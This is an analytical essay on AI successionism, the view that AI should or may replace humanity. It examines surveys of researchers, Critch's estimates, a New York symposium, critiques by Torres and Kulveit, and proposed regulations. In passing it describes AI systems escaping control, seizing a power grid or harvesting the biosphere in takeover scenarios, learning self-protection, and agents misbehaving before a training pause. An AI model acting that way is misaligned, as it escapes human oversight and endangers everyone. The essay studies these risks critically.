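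For *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed people who had thought about digital minds much more than the public has. They asked when computers capable of subjective experience will exist, how quickly these computers will multiply and how well their lives will go. They also asked whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, but not whether digital minds should replace anyone.

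*Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 experts. Their median estimate was a 50% chance that digital minds would exist by 2050. They expected that within about five years of the first digital mind, the combined capacity for welfare of all such minds would equal that of a billion humans. They were divided on a ban on creating digital minds, leaning slightly in favour. They also expected companies to lead the creation of digital minds, but only two of the 67 worked in industry. Caviola and Saad, who ran the survey, warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

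### Why the probability of extinction measures something else

The best-known survey of AI researchers is about how likely they think disaster is. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent, but some people gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

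These answers record what researchers expect, so they don't show what researchers want. Two researchers could both say 5 percent and want opposite outcomes. Critch puts the chance of extinction at 85 percent and works to prevent it. A committed successionist who expected governments to ban superintelligence soon might put it close to zero.

Ambiguous wording makes it even harder to infer attitudes from the numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, and the median was 25 percent. One said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like us were gone. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately gave power to a successor species that kept many of our values. So two people who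 were both certain that humanity would hand over power to kind machines might answer 0 and 100 percent, depending on how they understood the words.

The numbers also vary greatly between groups:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
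| The audience at a public event at Harvard | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
| 185 Americans | Extinction this century, any cause | 5% |

The Harvard audience answered a question adapted from one AI researchers had answered two years earlier, with slightly different wording and with ranges instead of exact numbers. Those changes and AI's progress in between may explain part of the gap. But people who go to an evening event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, as are people who work full time on AI safety.

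Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey of 2,778 researchers may have been biased towards alarm. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how dangerous the field thinks AI is. If researchers who don't mind humanity being replaced were less interested in answering, it might also understate how many would accept replacement.

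AI Impacts has also asked for something closer to a value judgement. Its *AI hopes and fears in numbers* shows how 355 machine learning researchers divided their expectations between good and bad results of human-level AI. But they judged how good the results would be "for humanity", so someone who wanted machines to inherit the universe could rate a result as extremely bad and still think it wonderful overall.

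Journalists sometimes try to infer people's attitudes from their forecasts and priorities. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline's claim that a quarter of voters don't care whether humanity survives is based on these two figures.

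A voter who can name only two issues may choose the ones that affect her this year. People can care about extinction and still rank it low, as the survey by Coleman and colleagues shows. In one of their American samples, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues and put it below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, even though two thirds of that sample had said that extinction would be bad.

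### Critch's estimate

Critch's figure is more relevant than any of these forecasts because it is about attitudes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he says he has met a surprising number of people who seem "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He thinks more than 1 percent of AI developers feel this way, and maybe as many as 10 percent. He bases this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, and says many of them told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

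This is worth taking seriously because people may tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell a pollster. But he doesn't say how many people he spoke to, what he asked them, or how many gave each answer. His range of 1 to 10 percent is also wide. If he spoke to 300 developers, it would mean anywhere from three to thirty people.

An invented example shows what better record-keeping would and wouldn't add. Suppose Critch had asked exactly 300 developers and 15 had said they accepted human extinction. That is 5 percent, but another 300 developers might have given a slightly different result by luck. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

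(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Of the 300 people asked, 5 percent said yes. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 8 percent, which looks quite precise.

The formula assumes that Critch picked the 300 developers at random. Suppose a fifth of all developers enjoy discussing the fate of humanity, and 9 percent of them accept extinction, while only 1 percent of the rest do. The true share of all developers is then 2.6 percent. But if half of Critch's conversations were with the talkative group, he would expect to find about 15 people out of 300 who accept extinction, or 5 percent. The interval of 3 to 8 percent would exclude the true share, and talking to thousands more people in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

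The answers may also be ambiguous. If five of the 15 were being provocative, or meant only that humans will eventually evolve into something else, the count falls to ten people, or 3.3 percent. If another 15 developers agreed with them but didn't say so, it rises to 30, or 10 percent. Either change would shift the result about as much as sampling error, or more, and statistical formulas can't be used to determine which of them happened.

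It is also unclear whether Critch's figure would make AI developers unusual. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 6.5 and 9.1 percent of ordinary people said that human extinction would be good, which is within Critch's range for developers. The comparison is rough, because it is easier to call extinction good in a survey than to be willing to cause it, and the respondents weren't thinking particularly of AI. Still, Critch's estimate alone doesn't show that misanthropy is more common in the AI industry than elsewhere.

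### The New York symposium

Sigal Samuel reported in Vox on Faggella's invitation-only symposium of September 2025, where the audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk. Afterwards, he and a couple of dozen guests went to a hotel balcony for drinks, where the AI company researcher told Samuel he was okay with no humans surviving.

She heard this herself, and the man was cheerful and specific about it, so at least one person in a major laboratory accepts replacement in its strongest form. But one example is almost no evidence of how many others do. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers could easily send one such person to a symposium whether 20 of his colleagues agreed with him or 400 did.

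The guests weren't representative of people in AI either. Anyone who found the idea repulsive would have had little reason to come except to argue, as Brad Carson did. Even so, the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity, others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind, and not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist".

Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and that the guests included laboratory staff and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella gave a different impression when he welcomed Carson to "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". He didn't present data, but if he was even roughly right, people who want AI to replace humanity are a minority everywhere else, presumably including the laboratories, though that minority could be 1 percent or 30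 percent.

### Questions a good survey would ask

A researcher could settle much of this fairly cheaply. The survey would have to separate what people expect from what they want, and say exactly what happens to humans in each future. These questions would be a reasonable start:

1. How likely is it that, by 2150, no biological humans will remain and AI systems will run what is left of civilisation?
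2. Suppose this happened because people freely chose to have fewer children, and the AI systems were conscious and happy. Would that be better than, worse than, or about as good as a future in which humans and happy AI systems both flourished?
3. Suppose instead that humans lived comfortably but could never again overrule AI systems on anything important. Would that be acceptable?
4. If governments could reliably prevent the future in question 2 at a modest cost, should they?
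5. Would it be acceptable for a company to bring about that future if most people objected?
6. Are you trying to bring about a future in which AI replaces humans? If you learned that your work was making one much more likely, would you continue?
7. In the futures you called acceptable, what did you imagine happening to people who are alive today?

Question 2 compares replacement with coexistence to show whether people want humans gone. Almost anyone might prefer happy machines to a dead planet, so that comparison would not show this. Question 4 separates people who accept replacement from those who are only resigned to it, since a resigned person should be glad to learn that governments could prevent it.

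The researcher should also give different people different versions of question 2. In one, the AI systems would feel nothing. In another, they would have killed everyone, and in a third, they would be uploaded humans. If acceptance fell sharply when the AI systems felt nothing, that would suggest people cared about experience. If it hardly changed, people might care more about intelligence or progress, or they might not have read the question carefully.

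People don't always accept the assumptions in a survey question. In *The Long-Term Future*, 403 college-educated Americans compared a civilisation of one billion people in each generation with one of ten billion. They were told to assume that neither had a shortage of resources or a problem with overpopulation. Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller one, 25 said it would have more resources and 22 said it would be less crowded. People who read about happy, conscious machines may likewise still picture an armed robot, so question 7 asks them what they imagined.

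A commenter on that survey also warned that people often agree with a statement and then with its opposite. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 47.9 percent of one sample agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2 percent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. Some people probably agreed with both. They might have been thinking of humans using AI to kill one another, or they might just have tended to agree with whatever they were asked. To check, a researcher could ask half the sample whether humans should stay in charge even if AI becomes wiser than they are, and the other half whether humans should hand over control to AI in that case.

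Getting people to answer a survey may be harder than writing the questions. Nearly four times as many researchers ignored the survey in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* as answered it. AI Impacts had tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded, by offering money and saying little about the subject in the invitation. That was sensible, but it couldn't show what the non-responders thought. If 18 of 355 people accepted replacement and 1,400 never replied, the share of everyone invited who accepted it could in theory be anywhere from 1 percent, if no non-responders did, to 81 percent, if all of them did. A researcher could narrow this range by paying a random group of non-responders much more to answer, then comparing their answers with those of the original respondents.

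Some people would hide their views even in an anonymous survey. A researcher can reassure them by having everyone toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate how many people accept replacement. If 5 percent did, about 52.5 percent would say yes. But the coin adds noise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 5 percent from zero. A plain anonymous question to 2,778 people would have a margin of less than one point, if they answered honestly.

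A survey of leaders would need a different approach because there are so few of them. If fifty people run or fund the most important AI companies, a researcher should try to ask all fifty. Each answer would count for two percentage points, and colleagues might recognise a distinctive one, so few leaders would be frank. Asking each of them questions 4 and 5 in public would probably be more useful, because people would also learn something from a refusal to answer.

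## Whether these values are themselves a danger

However many people in AI accept replacement, their attitude endangers everyone else only if it changes what they do. Values-based risk comes from what people want or tolerate, unlike technical failure, in which a machine does something its makers didn't want. If a laboratory asks an AI to cure a disease and the AI takes over a power grid to run more experiments, that is a technical failure. If a landowner asks an obedient AI to clear every farm in a region for data centres and it does, the technology has worked, and the danger comes from what the landowner wants.

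Jacobin reports that Yann LeCun, who then ran AI at Meta, answered fears of extinction by saying, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This assumes that people will recognise the danger in time and that everyone able to build such an AI wants to avoid that danger. Someone who didn't mind machines replacing humanity might recognise the danger and build the AI anyway.

Better engineering alone would not remove this danger, as a simple calculation shows. Let t be the chance that AI escapes human control and ends humanity. Let v be the chance that, if AI stays under control, people use it to end humanity or let humanity end. The total risk is then:

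t + (1 − t)v

If t is 30 percent and v is 5 percent, both invented figures, the total risk is 33.5 percent, and values account for about a tenth of it. If researchers cut t to 5 percent, the total falls to 9.75 percent, but values now account for almost half. The part due to values rises from 3.5 to 4.75 percentage points because people are more likely to have obedient AI to misuse. Work on obedience is still well worth doing, since it removes most of the risk in this example.

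*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. It counts a war as intentional even if each side wanted to kill only its enemies, so an "omnicide" can be intentional without anyone wanting humanity to end. In the paper's invented examples, the only people who want humanity to end are those in the small group.

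In their example where nobody intends to kill, people befriend their robots and start to see them as slaves who deserve freedom. Governments give the robots legal rights, the robots come to outnumber human workers and voters, and solar panels gradually cover the farmland until most people starve. The story illustrates how generous values could also be dangerous if people don't think about where they lead, though it isn't evidence that any of these steps is likely.

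### From belief to harm

Someone who was content for machines to replace humanity would have less reason to spend money on preventing it. Jacobin reported in 2024 that orders of magnitude more money and people were going into making AI more powerful than into making it safer or less biased. But a company that only wanted to sell AI would also spend most of its money on making it work. To show that the belief itself reduces safety budgets, researchers would have to compare companies whose leaders hold it with similar companies whose leaders don't, and too few leaders are openly successionist for that. The belief could also increase safety spending, because anyone who wants a conscious and kind successor, as Faggella does, needs a lot of research to make one.

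The evidence about regulation is better, because people oppose it in public and give their reasons. Sutton says we should not resist succession, and he also opposes central control of AI. According to Jacobin, e/acc formed in reaction to calls to slow AI down. In both cases the philosophy probably contributes to the politics, though Sutton also generally prefers decentralised cooperation, and someone could share that preference without wanting a digital successor.

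Marc Andreessen opposes regulation at least as strongly, but for a different reason. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts that Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed ideas such as "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as enemies of progress. Andreessen also claimed in it that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This argument for saving humans may be a bad one, since it ignores the people AI might kill, but it doesn't require any sympathy for replacing humanity.

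Tolerating economic displacement takes the least effort, because it only requires doing nothing. Critch expects a small minority to accept industrial dehumanization knowingly, but this is a forecast, and the evidence so far is only of a motive. Lovely describes an obedient AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, one that needs no wages or bathroom breaks and poses no risk of forming a union. An employer could want such a worker without having any opinion about human survival. Many employers probably expect the people they replace to find other jobs, in which case they are mistaken about the danger rather than content with it.

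The most direct harm would come from somebody releasing an AI intended to replace humanity. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a small group using AI to carry out a plan to kill everyone, after jokes about destroying humanity have made the idea more respectable. They note that some groups have openly called for human extinction, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991. Because that movement advocates voluntary extinction, it is poor evidence that people would use force. They don't cite any real attempt to replace humanity with AI. This is only slightly reassuring, because no AI has yet been powerful enough to do it, and it would take only one successful attempt to end humanity.

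One anecdote suggests that the belief may also change how people live. In an interview that Truthdig quotes, Jaron Lanier recalls a lunch in Palo Alto at which some young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby" because loving a human child would distract them from their commitment to the AI of the future. They may not have been serious, and choosing not to have children harms nobody. But people who would give up having a family for the sake of AI might also be willing to put other people's families at risk.

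### Critch's six motives

Critch's list of motives in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* is helpful because it includes people who have no philosophy of machines at all. His evidence varies from one motive to another:

| Motive | Why the person accepts extinction | What Critch offers as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism or tribalism | They expect to die anyway and care more about their own goals or their group's | A comparison with tobacco companies, and with arms dealers who stoke conflicts |
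| Shortsightedness | They are fixated on something they want sooner | A comparison with oil executives who do nothing about global warming |
| Misanthropy | They think humanity is harmful or evil | His statement that some people feel this way |
| Sacrificial transhumanism | They think a transhumanist future is worth the loss of humanity | People he has met |
| Romance with AI | They find it beautiful to give up their own life, or everyone's, for an artificial loved one | Cases he believes he has seen |
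| AI as offspring | They think it natural for humanity's children to take its place | People he has met |

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because a tobacco executive doesn't have to smoke. Critch thinks the last humans could die before 2050, so a selfish 35-year-old who believed him would have good reason to object. But he might also think the outcome would be the same without him, and take part to get rich in the meantime. Egoism is therefore most dangerous when each person's contribution is small, as it would be in a gradual takeover of the economy.

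Shortsighted people may not fit Critch's definition of successionism, which requires foreseeing extinction and accepting it. An executive who never thinks beyond the next product launch has done neither. He could still cause as much harm as a successionist, but he might change course if someone made him look at the evidence, unlike a person who had already looked and didn't care.

Critch replies to misanthropes that destroying humanity is far too great a punishment for what it has done. It would also fall on the wrong people, including every child. Misanthropes who are angry about the environment have a further reason to reconsider, because machines might treat it worse than people do. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, the AI systems that take over eventually harvest the whole living world for building materials and fuel.

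Critch calls artificial romance one of the fastest-growing uses of AI, though he accepts that it doesn't have to turn anyone against humanity. The people most affected would usually be customers rather than engineers, so they would have influence mainly through what they bought and how they voted. The company that ran the chatbot would also have considerable power over what the chatbot encouraged them to want.

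Some people see AI as humanity's children, and others would sacrifice humanity for transhumanism. Critch replies to both that neither developing AI nor enhancing people requires sacrificing humanity. If he is right, both groups could have nearly everything they want without anyone dying.

Critch worries that people with different motives could work together without saying which kind of successionist they are. That seems plausible while they share an immediate goal. An egoist might fund a company that employs an engineer who regards AI as his child. But they would probably quarrel once the AI existed, because the egoist would want it to serve him and the engineer would want to set it free.

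Critch and Tsimerman give a separate list of reasons why people might want to kill everyone. Some want justice for past evils, some want to end human suffering, and some want to feel powerful. Others want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans without inheriting their flaws. Only this last group needs to value AI as more than a weapon, so arguments about whether machines deserve the world would not deter the others.

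### Torres's charge of "pro-extinctionism"

Émile Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for a wide range of views that accept or welcome the end of our species. In Truthdig, Torres argues that people should treat Silicon Valley's ideologies as an existential threat "no less serious than thermonuclear war". Torres also says we should see companies like OpenAI as "Agents of Doom", the risk scholar Luke Kemp's term, and as driven by an almost religious conviction that humanity will end when superintelligence arrives.

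The charge is fair against someone who wants machines to take over even if people object. Torres rightly points out that most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to end insist that it be voluntary, whereas e/acc is compatible with machines taking over by force. Whether someone would accept a takeover by force is a better guide to how dangerous they might be than whether they think the universe would be better without humans.

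Torres also applies the charge to transhumanists and longtermists, who think protecting the far future should be among humanity's main priorities. Many of them campaign against human extinction, but in Truthdig Torres accuses them of using "humanity" in an unusual sense that includes posthuman descendants. By that definition, humanity could survive even if every member of *Homo sapiens* died. Torres's example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that fulfilling our potential would probably mean becoming "something beyond the humanity of today".

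The ambiguity is real, and anyone campaigning against extinction should say what they want to preserve. But Ord wrote about people changing, not about getting rid of those who decline to change. Torres adds the idea of getting rid of them, reasoning that posthumans would have no reason to keep an inferior species around. This may be a sensible prediction, but it isn't something Ord wants. Ćirković's objection to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism applies here.

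Torres extends the charge further by calling the goal of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, extinctionism in an "obvious and undeniable" sense. Torres argues that merging brains with AI moves us towards a future in which posthumans dominate. By this standard, a surgeon who gives paralysed patients an implant that lets them control a computer might be helping to end the species.

Supporters of e/acc have also denied the charge. Garry Tan wrote that e/acc is not about replacing humans with robots and that more technology means more humans. One issue of the movement's newsletter reads, "We are humans, and we love humans", while another contains the statement that e/acc "isn't human-centric". Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. They may be, but people in a loose online movement can also disagree with each other, and Tan's denial is the best available evidence of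 his own view.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a harder case for Torres because he accepts replacement in principle but opposes the research most likely to bring it about. He did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that AGI could kill everyone. Yet he said in an interview that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that we don't face this choice, and that he doesn't think anyone should build superintelligence in the near future.

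Yudkowsky may not be unusual in this. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI. This is the writer's impression, not a survey result. But if it's even partly true, accepting replacement in principle tells us little about whether someone is dangerous. What they expect the AI to be like and whether they are willing to wait matter more.

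People can also have the opposite influence from the one they intend. At seventeen, Yudkowsky published a manifesto demanding a superintelligence to solve humanity's problems, and he later regarded this as a terrible mistake. According to Jacobin, Altman nevertheless said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get early funding from Peter Thiel and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating or teasing, but warning that AI will be the most important invention in history also attracts people who want to invent it.

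### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why people adopt successionism, not whether it's true. He uses "meme" in its original sense of an idea that spreads from person to person. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts the world and tries to reduce its errors. People also feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes a common conflict can therefore spread even if it's false or bad for the people who adopt it.

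He thinks people who build AI have a particularly painful conflict. Almost everyone wants to see themselves as good, yet most of these people know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and work to make it more capable anyway. Other tensions add to this. It is sad to think about becoming obsolete, and dreadful to think about extinction. Nobody wants later generations to condemn them, and it is hard to give up the belief that technology generally improves life.

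Successionism would remove all of these tensions. If digital minds are humanity's rightful heirs, building them is heroic, human obsolescence is part of a larger success, and the future will be good even without us. Kulveit thinks this idea could have arisen without anyone designing it. People mix older ideas and pass on whichever mixture feels best. These older ideas include disgust at human cruelty, sympathy for minds unlike ours, Moravec's "mind children" and the claim that history has a direction.

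Some of the discomfort is easy to observe. In a 2022 survey cited by Jacobin, nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a man who gives Claude problems that have stumped his team and gets impressive solutions within minutes. He doesn't mind the help, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, and he feels replaceable or even obsolete. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes a related attitude, "doomer accelerationism", in which people build what they fear because they hope to learn to control it or can't think of anything else to do.

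None of this shows that discomfort turns people into successionists. The man with the stumped team might just as easily come to hate AI. Kulveit lists other ways to feel better, which he considers more common than successionism, such as believing that it's best for the good people to build AGI, that safety researchers need to be close to the work, or that the risk isn't very high. His theory therefore explains why someone building AI might want an excuse, but not why they would choose successionism.

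The idea is also unlikely to have come from discomfort, since Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody was close to building a machine that could replace humanity. This doesn't contradict Kulveit, who is explaining why old ideas gain new followers. Kulveit's theory can be tested, though. Kulveit says the tension grows as AGI gets closer and as people work closer to it. If so, successionism should be more common among people who make AI more capable than among similar computer scientists who don't, and it should become more common over time. Surveying new employees before they start and again after two years would be a better test, because people who already accepted replacement might be more likely to take such jobs.

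A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that it's bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit gives some direct arguments, but only in an appendix. The commenter added that somebody could write almost the same post about AI safety, and suggested that Kulveit's theory was a new weapon for the safety side. People who work on safety also get to be heroes, and would be uncomfortable learning that they had spent years on a danger that didn't exist. The commenter would have preferred three separate posts: first a neutral one about how ideologies spread, then one refuting successionism, and finally one explaining its appeal.

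Another commenter strongly disagreed. They called people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity a danger to the human race, and said Kulveit's post was a brilliant analysis of how someone becomes one of them. Kulveit accepted part of the earlier objection. He said he had overlapping concerns about how fear of AI spreads and had made notes for a post about it, and he agreed that he could have used several examples. But he thought that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, so any example would have annoyed somebody.

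The objection seems right about what the theory can prove. Someone might accept Shiller's argument because it makes his job feel noble, and the argument could still be true. Kulveit's theory is more useful for examining yourself than for winning a debate. He advises people to pause when they meet a surprisingly elegant answer to their worries about AI, especially if it makes them the hero, and safety researchers could follow that advice too.

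The critic who told the story of the plastic forest looks for cultural causes. One is San Francisco, where a person can step over people suffering on the pavement while driverless cars pass, and may conclude that people are the problem. Another is the habit of replacing judgement with procedure. Institutions often respond to an official's bad decision by adding rules. An AI that makes the decision seems to be the ultimate rule, and anyone who follows it can say the choice wasn't theirs.

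The critic considers love of mathematics the deepest cause. A gifted child discovers in mathematics a world where everything makes sense and effort reliably brings understanding and power. After years there, the child may start to feel that whatever is pure and abstract must be better than messy human life. Successionism also resembles earlier moral progress, in which people ended many injustices by learning to care about those they had excluded. Caring about machines looks like the next step, although the earlier movements didn't require anyone already included to disappear.

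These explanations are easy to invent after the fact. San Francisco can't explain the views of Schmidhuber, who has directed an institute in Switzerland, or Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Hospitals and city governments rely heavily on procedures but don't produce many successionists. The explanation from mathematics fits the best-known advocates better, since most of them are technical people, but the great majority of mathematicians don't seem to be successionists.

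### Profit, rivalry and small numbers

Most of the conduct that worries critics of successionism can be explained more simply: AI companies want money, and each is afraid that another will get ahead. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Though the remark sounds like a joke, it shows how someone could keep building AI without finding extinction acceptable or even thinking about it much. Lovely concludes that the most meaningful divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. He also expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be so valuable that unplugging it would be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

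One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask whether a company wants its AI to obey. A company that wants profit needs obedient AI, because customers won't pay for a machine that ignores them, while a committed successionist who wants AI to choose its own future needs AI that eventually stops obeying. On this test, the companies look much more interested in profit. They sell assistants that follow instructions, and OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after its agents misbehaved. Kulveit observes that developers often instruct AI systems to deny being conscious and to seem content with servitude, which would be odd if the developers saw AI as humanity's rightful heir.

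This is a strong reply to Torres's claim that an almost religious conviction drives the companies. It works less well against Critch, who counts egoists as successionists if they foresee extinction and accept it. In his view, the desire for profit can itself be the value that makes someone dangerous. But under that definition "successionism" includes ordinary greed, and a campaign against strange philosophies would miss most of the people the term covers.

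Another objection is that successionists may be too few to matter. That depends on how many people a harmful act needs. Suppose each of n people could release a dangerous AI alone, and each has an independent probability p of being willing to. The chance that at least one is willing is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with sole control of a powerful AI has a 1 percent chance of favouring release, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 percent with one person, about 10 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If a nine-person board decides by majority vote instead, the chance that five or more members favour release is only about 1 in 30,000, even if each has a 5 percent chance of favouring it. A small minority could therefore be very dangerous if many people had sole control of powerful AI, but would matter much less if every important decision needed several people to agree.

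The calculation assumes that people make up their minds independently, and colleagues often don't. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, employees of robotics companies become increasingly hostile to their governments. Those who disagree resign, which leaves the rest more extreme. Something similar could happen at a laboratory whose leader accepted humanity's replacement. A board of those who stayed would offer much less protection than the figure of 1 in 30,000 suggests.

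Condemning successionism could also stop people from asking legitimate moral questions about whether some AI systems are moral patients and what we would owe them. One of the critic's readers argued that a society that refuses to question human control may answer these questions badly. A researcher who found good evidence that an AI was suffering might not publish it if her colleagues treated sympathy for machines as the first sign of wanting humanity dead. Stigma would also make people who do accept replacement keep quiet, so everyone else would know less about them.

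But not every criticism is an attempt to silence someone. People should be able to tell Shiller that his conclusion is horrifying and still publish and answer his argument. He wrote as a philosopher, without the power to bring about what he recommended, and he ruled out force. An executive who privately accepted the same argument, and then changed what his company built, would deserve much closer attention.

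### What might reduce the danger

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made modern AI possible. When Lovely asked him about Page and Sutton, Bengio said that what they want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thinks "this should be criminalized". Lovely asked what exactly he would outlaw, and Bengio said attempts to create AI that could overpower people and would have its "own self-interest by design". He has compared such a ban to the laws against cloning humans.

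His proposal would punish people only for what they build, so Sutton could still give speeches. Most countries already restrict things that endanger everyone, such as making biological weapons, whatever the maker believes. The words "by design" would be hard to apply, because an AI might learn to protect itself without anyone having wanted it to, since this helps with almost any task. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the engineers intended. It would be easier to enforce a law against building systems above some level of capability without proof that people could control them, though judging that proof would still be hard.

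Even if perfectly enforced, Bengio's law would not cover an obedient AI with an indifferent owner, because such an AI has no self-interest. To address this danger, Critch suggests that governments require human involvement in industry, for example so that a person is accountable when something goes wrong. These rules could easily become a formality. Critch and Tsimerman imagine AI-run companies whose human employees spend their days carrying out instructions and feel like rubber stamps. A useful law would have to give the human time to understand each important decision and the power to refuse it.

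Governments could also make technology leaders disclose their views on replacement. The public has an interest in knowing whether someone who controls a very powerful AI would object to human extinction. But successionists could lie, and a government that can demand executives' opinions about humanity's future can also demand their religious beliefs. It would be safer to make companies disclose their plans. The law could require each company to publish the conditions under which it would let an AI act without anyone able to overrule it, and could hold its directors liable if they violated those conditions.

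OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let in outside evaluators, who are better at testing models than at finding out what a chief executive wants or would tolerate. They could, however, check who can release a model or switch off its safeguards. If one person can do either alone, and there is a 1 percent chance that this person would be willing to misuse that power, the company could require a second person's approval. If the second person has the same 1 percent chance and neither influences the other, the chance that both would be willing is 1 in 10,000.

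Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with an AI company's importance to society, and compare them with the rules for the world's largest banks. Those rules have five tiers, and regulators keep the strictest one empty to deter banks from growing into it. Rules like these, together with support for new competitors, could stop a few companies from becoming too influential, so the values of any one leader would matter less. But more companies would also mean more leaders, and a greater chance that at least one would be willing to do something terrible. So limits on size would need to come with limits on what anyone could release alone.

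Chin and colleagues count choosing goals as part of control, so they would say that people who let AI choose humanity's goals had lost control, even if the AI then looked after them well. They mention Way of the Future, a short-lived attempt to found a religion around a "Godhead" based on AI, and warn that a more successful ideology might persuade people to give up choosing their own goals. They advise humanity to change its goals slowly and to check the benefits first. Their historical example is Christianity, which they say began to flourish in third-century Rome after Christians cared for plague victims whom others had abandoned, and people saw that more of them survived.

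They suggest making such choices at the United Nations, and say its slowness may be an advantage. That would be true only if AI companies had to wait for its decisions. If a company can release a new system every few months while diplomats negotiate a declaration, the company will make most of the decisions.

Other proposed remedies are cultural. Critch would like more social movements and events that leave people glad to be alive and glad that others are too. The critic of the plastic forest wants people to feel entitled to defend their place in the world without having to prove that the universe is better for it. A reader replied that founders of AI companies could feel just as entitled to defend their own plans, and so could an AI. This is a fair objection to relying on entitlement alone, but not to the more modest idea that people who like being human are less likely to want humanity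 to end.

Critch supports industries that serve humans. He starts with health care, partly because he thinks it forces AI developers to deal with autonomy and informed consent. Health care AI is also relatively safe internationally, because the United States and China would worry less about each other's hospitals than about AI that was very good at education or entertainment, which could spread propaganda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he volunteers, gives grants to businesses that serve humans and takes no equity in them. Critch has his own health care company, so he has a financial interest in this argument, which he openly acknowledges.

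Profitable hospitals might weaken one of the most appealing reasons for taking risks, though they would not make an indifferent mine owner care about humanity. Critch thinks that the more good people do with existing AI, the less desperate they will be for a superintelligence to solve all their problems. A patient whose cancer responds to a treatment that today's AI helped find has less to lose from a ten-year delay, and so less reason to agree with Andreessen that slowing down is a form of murder.
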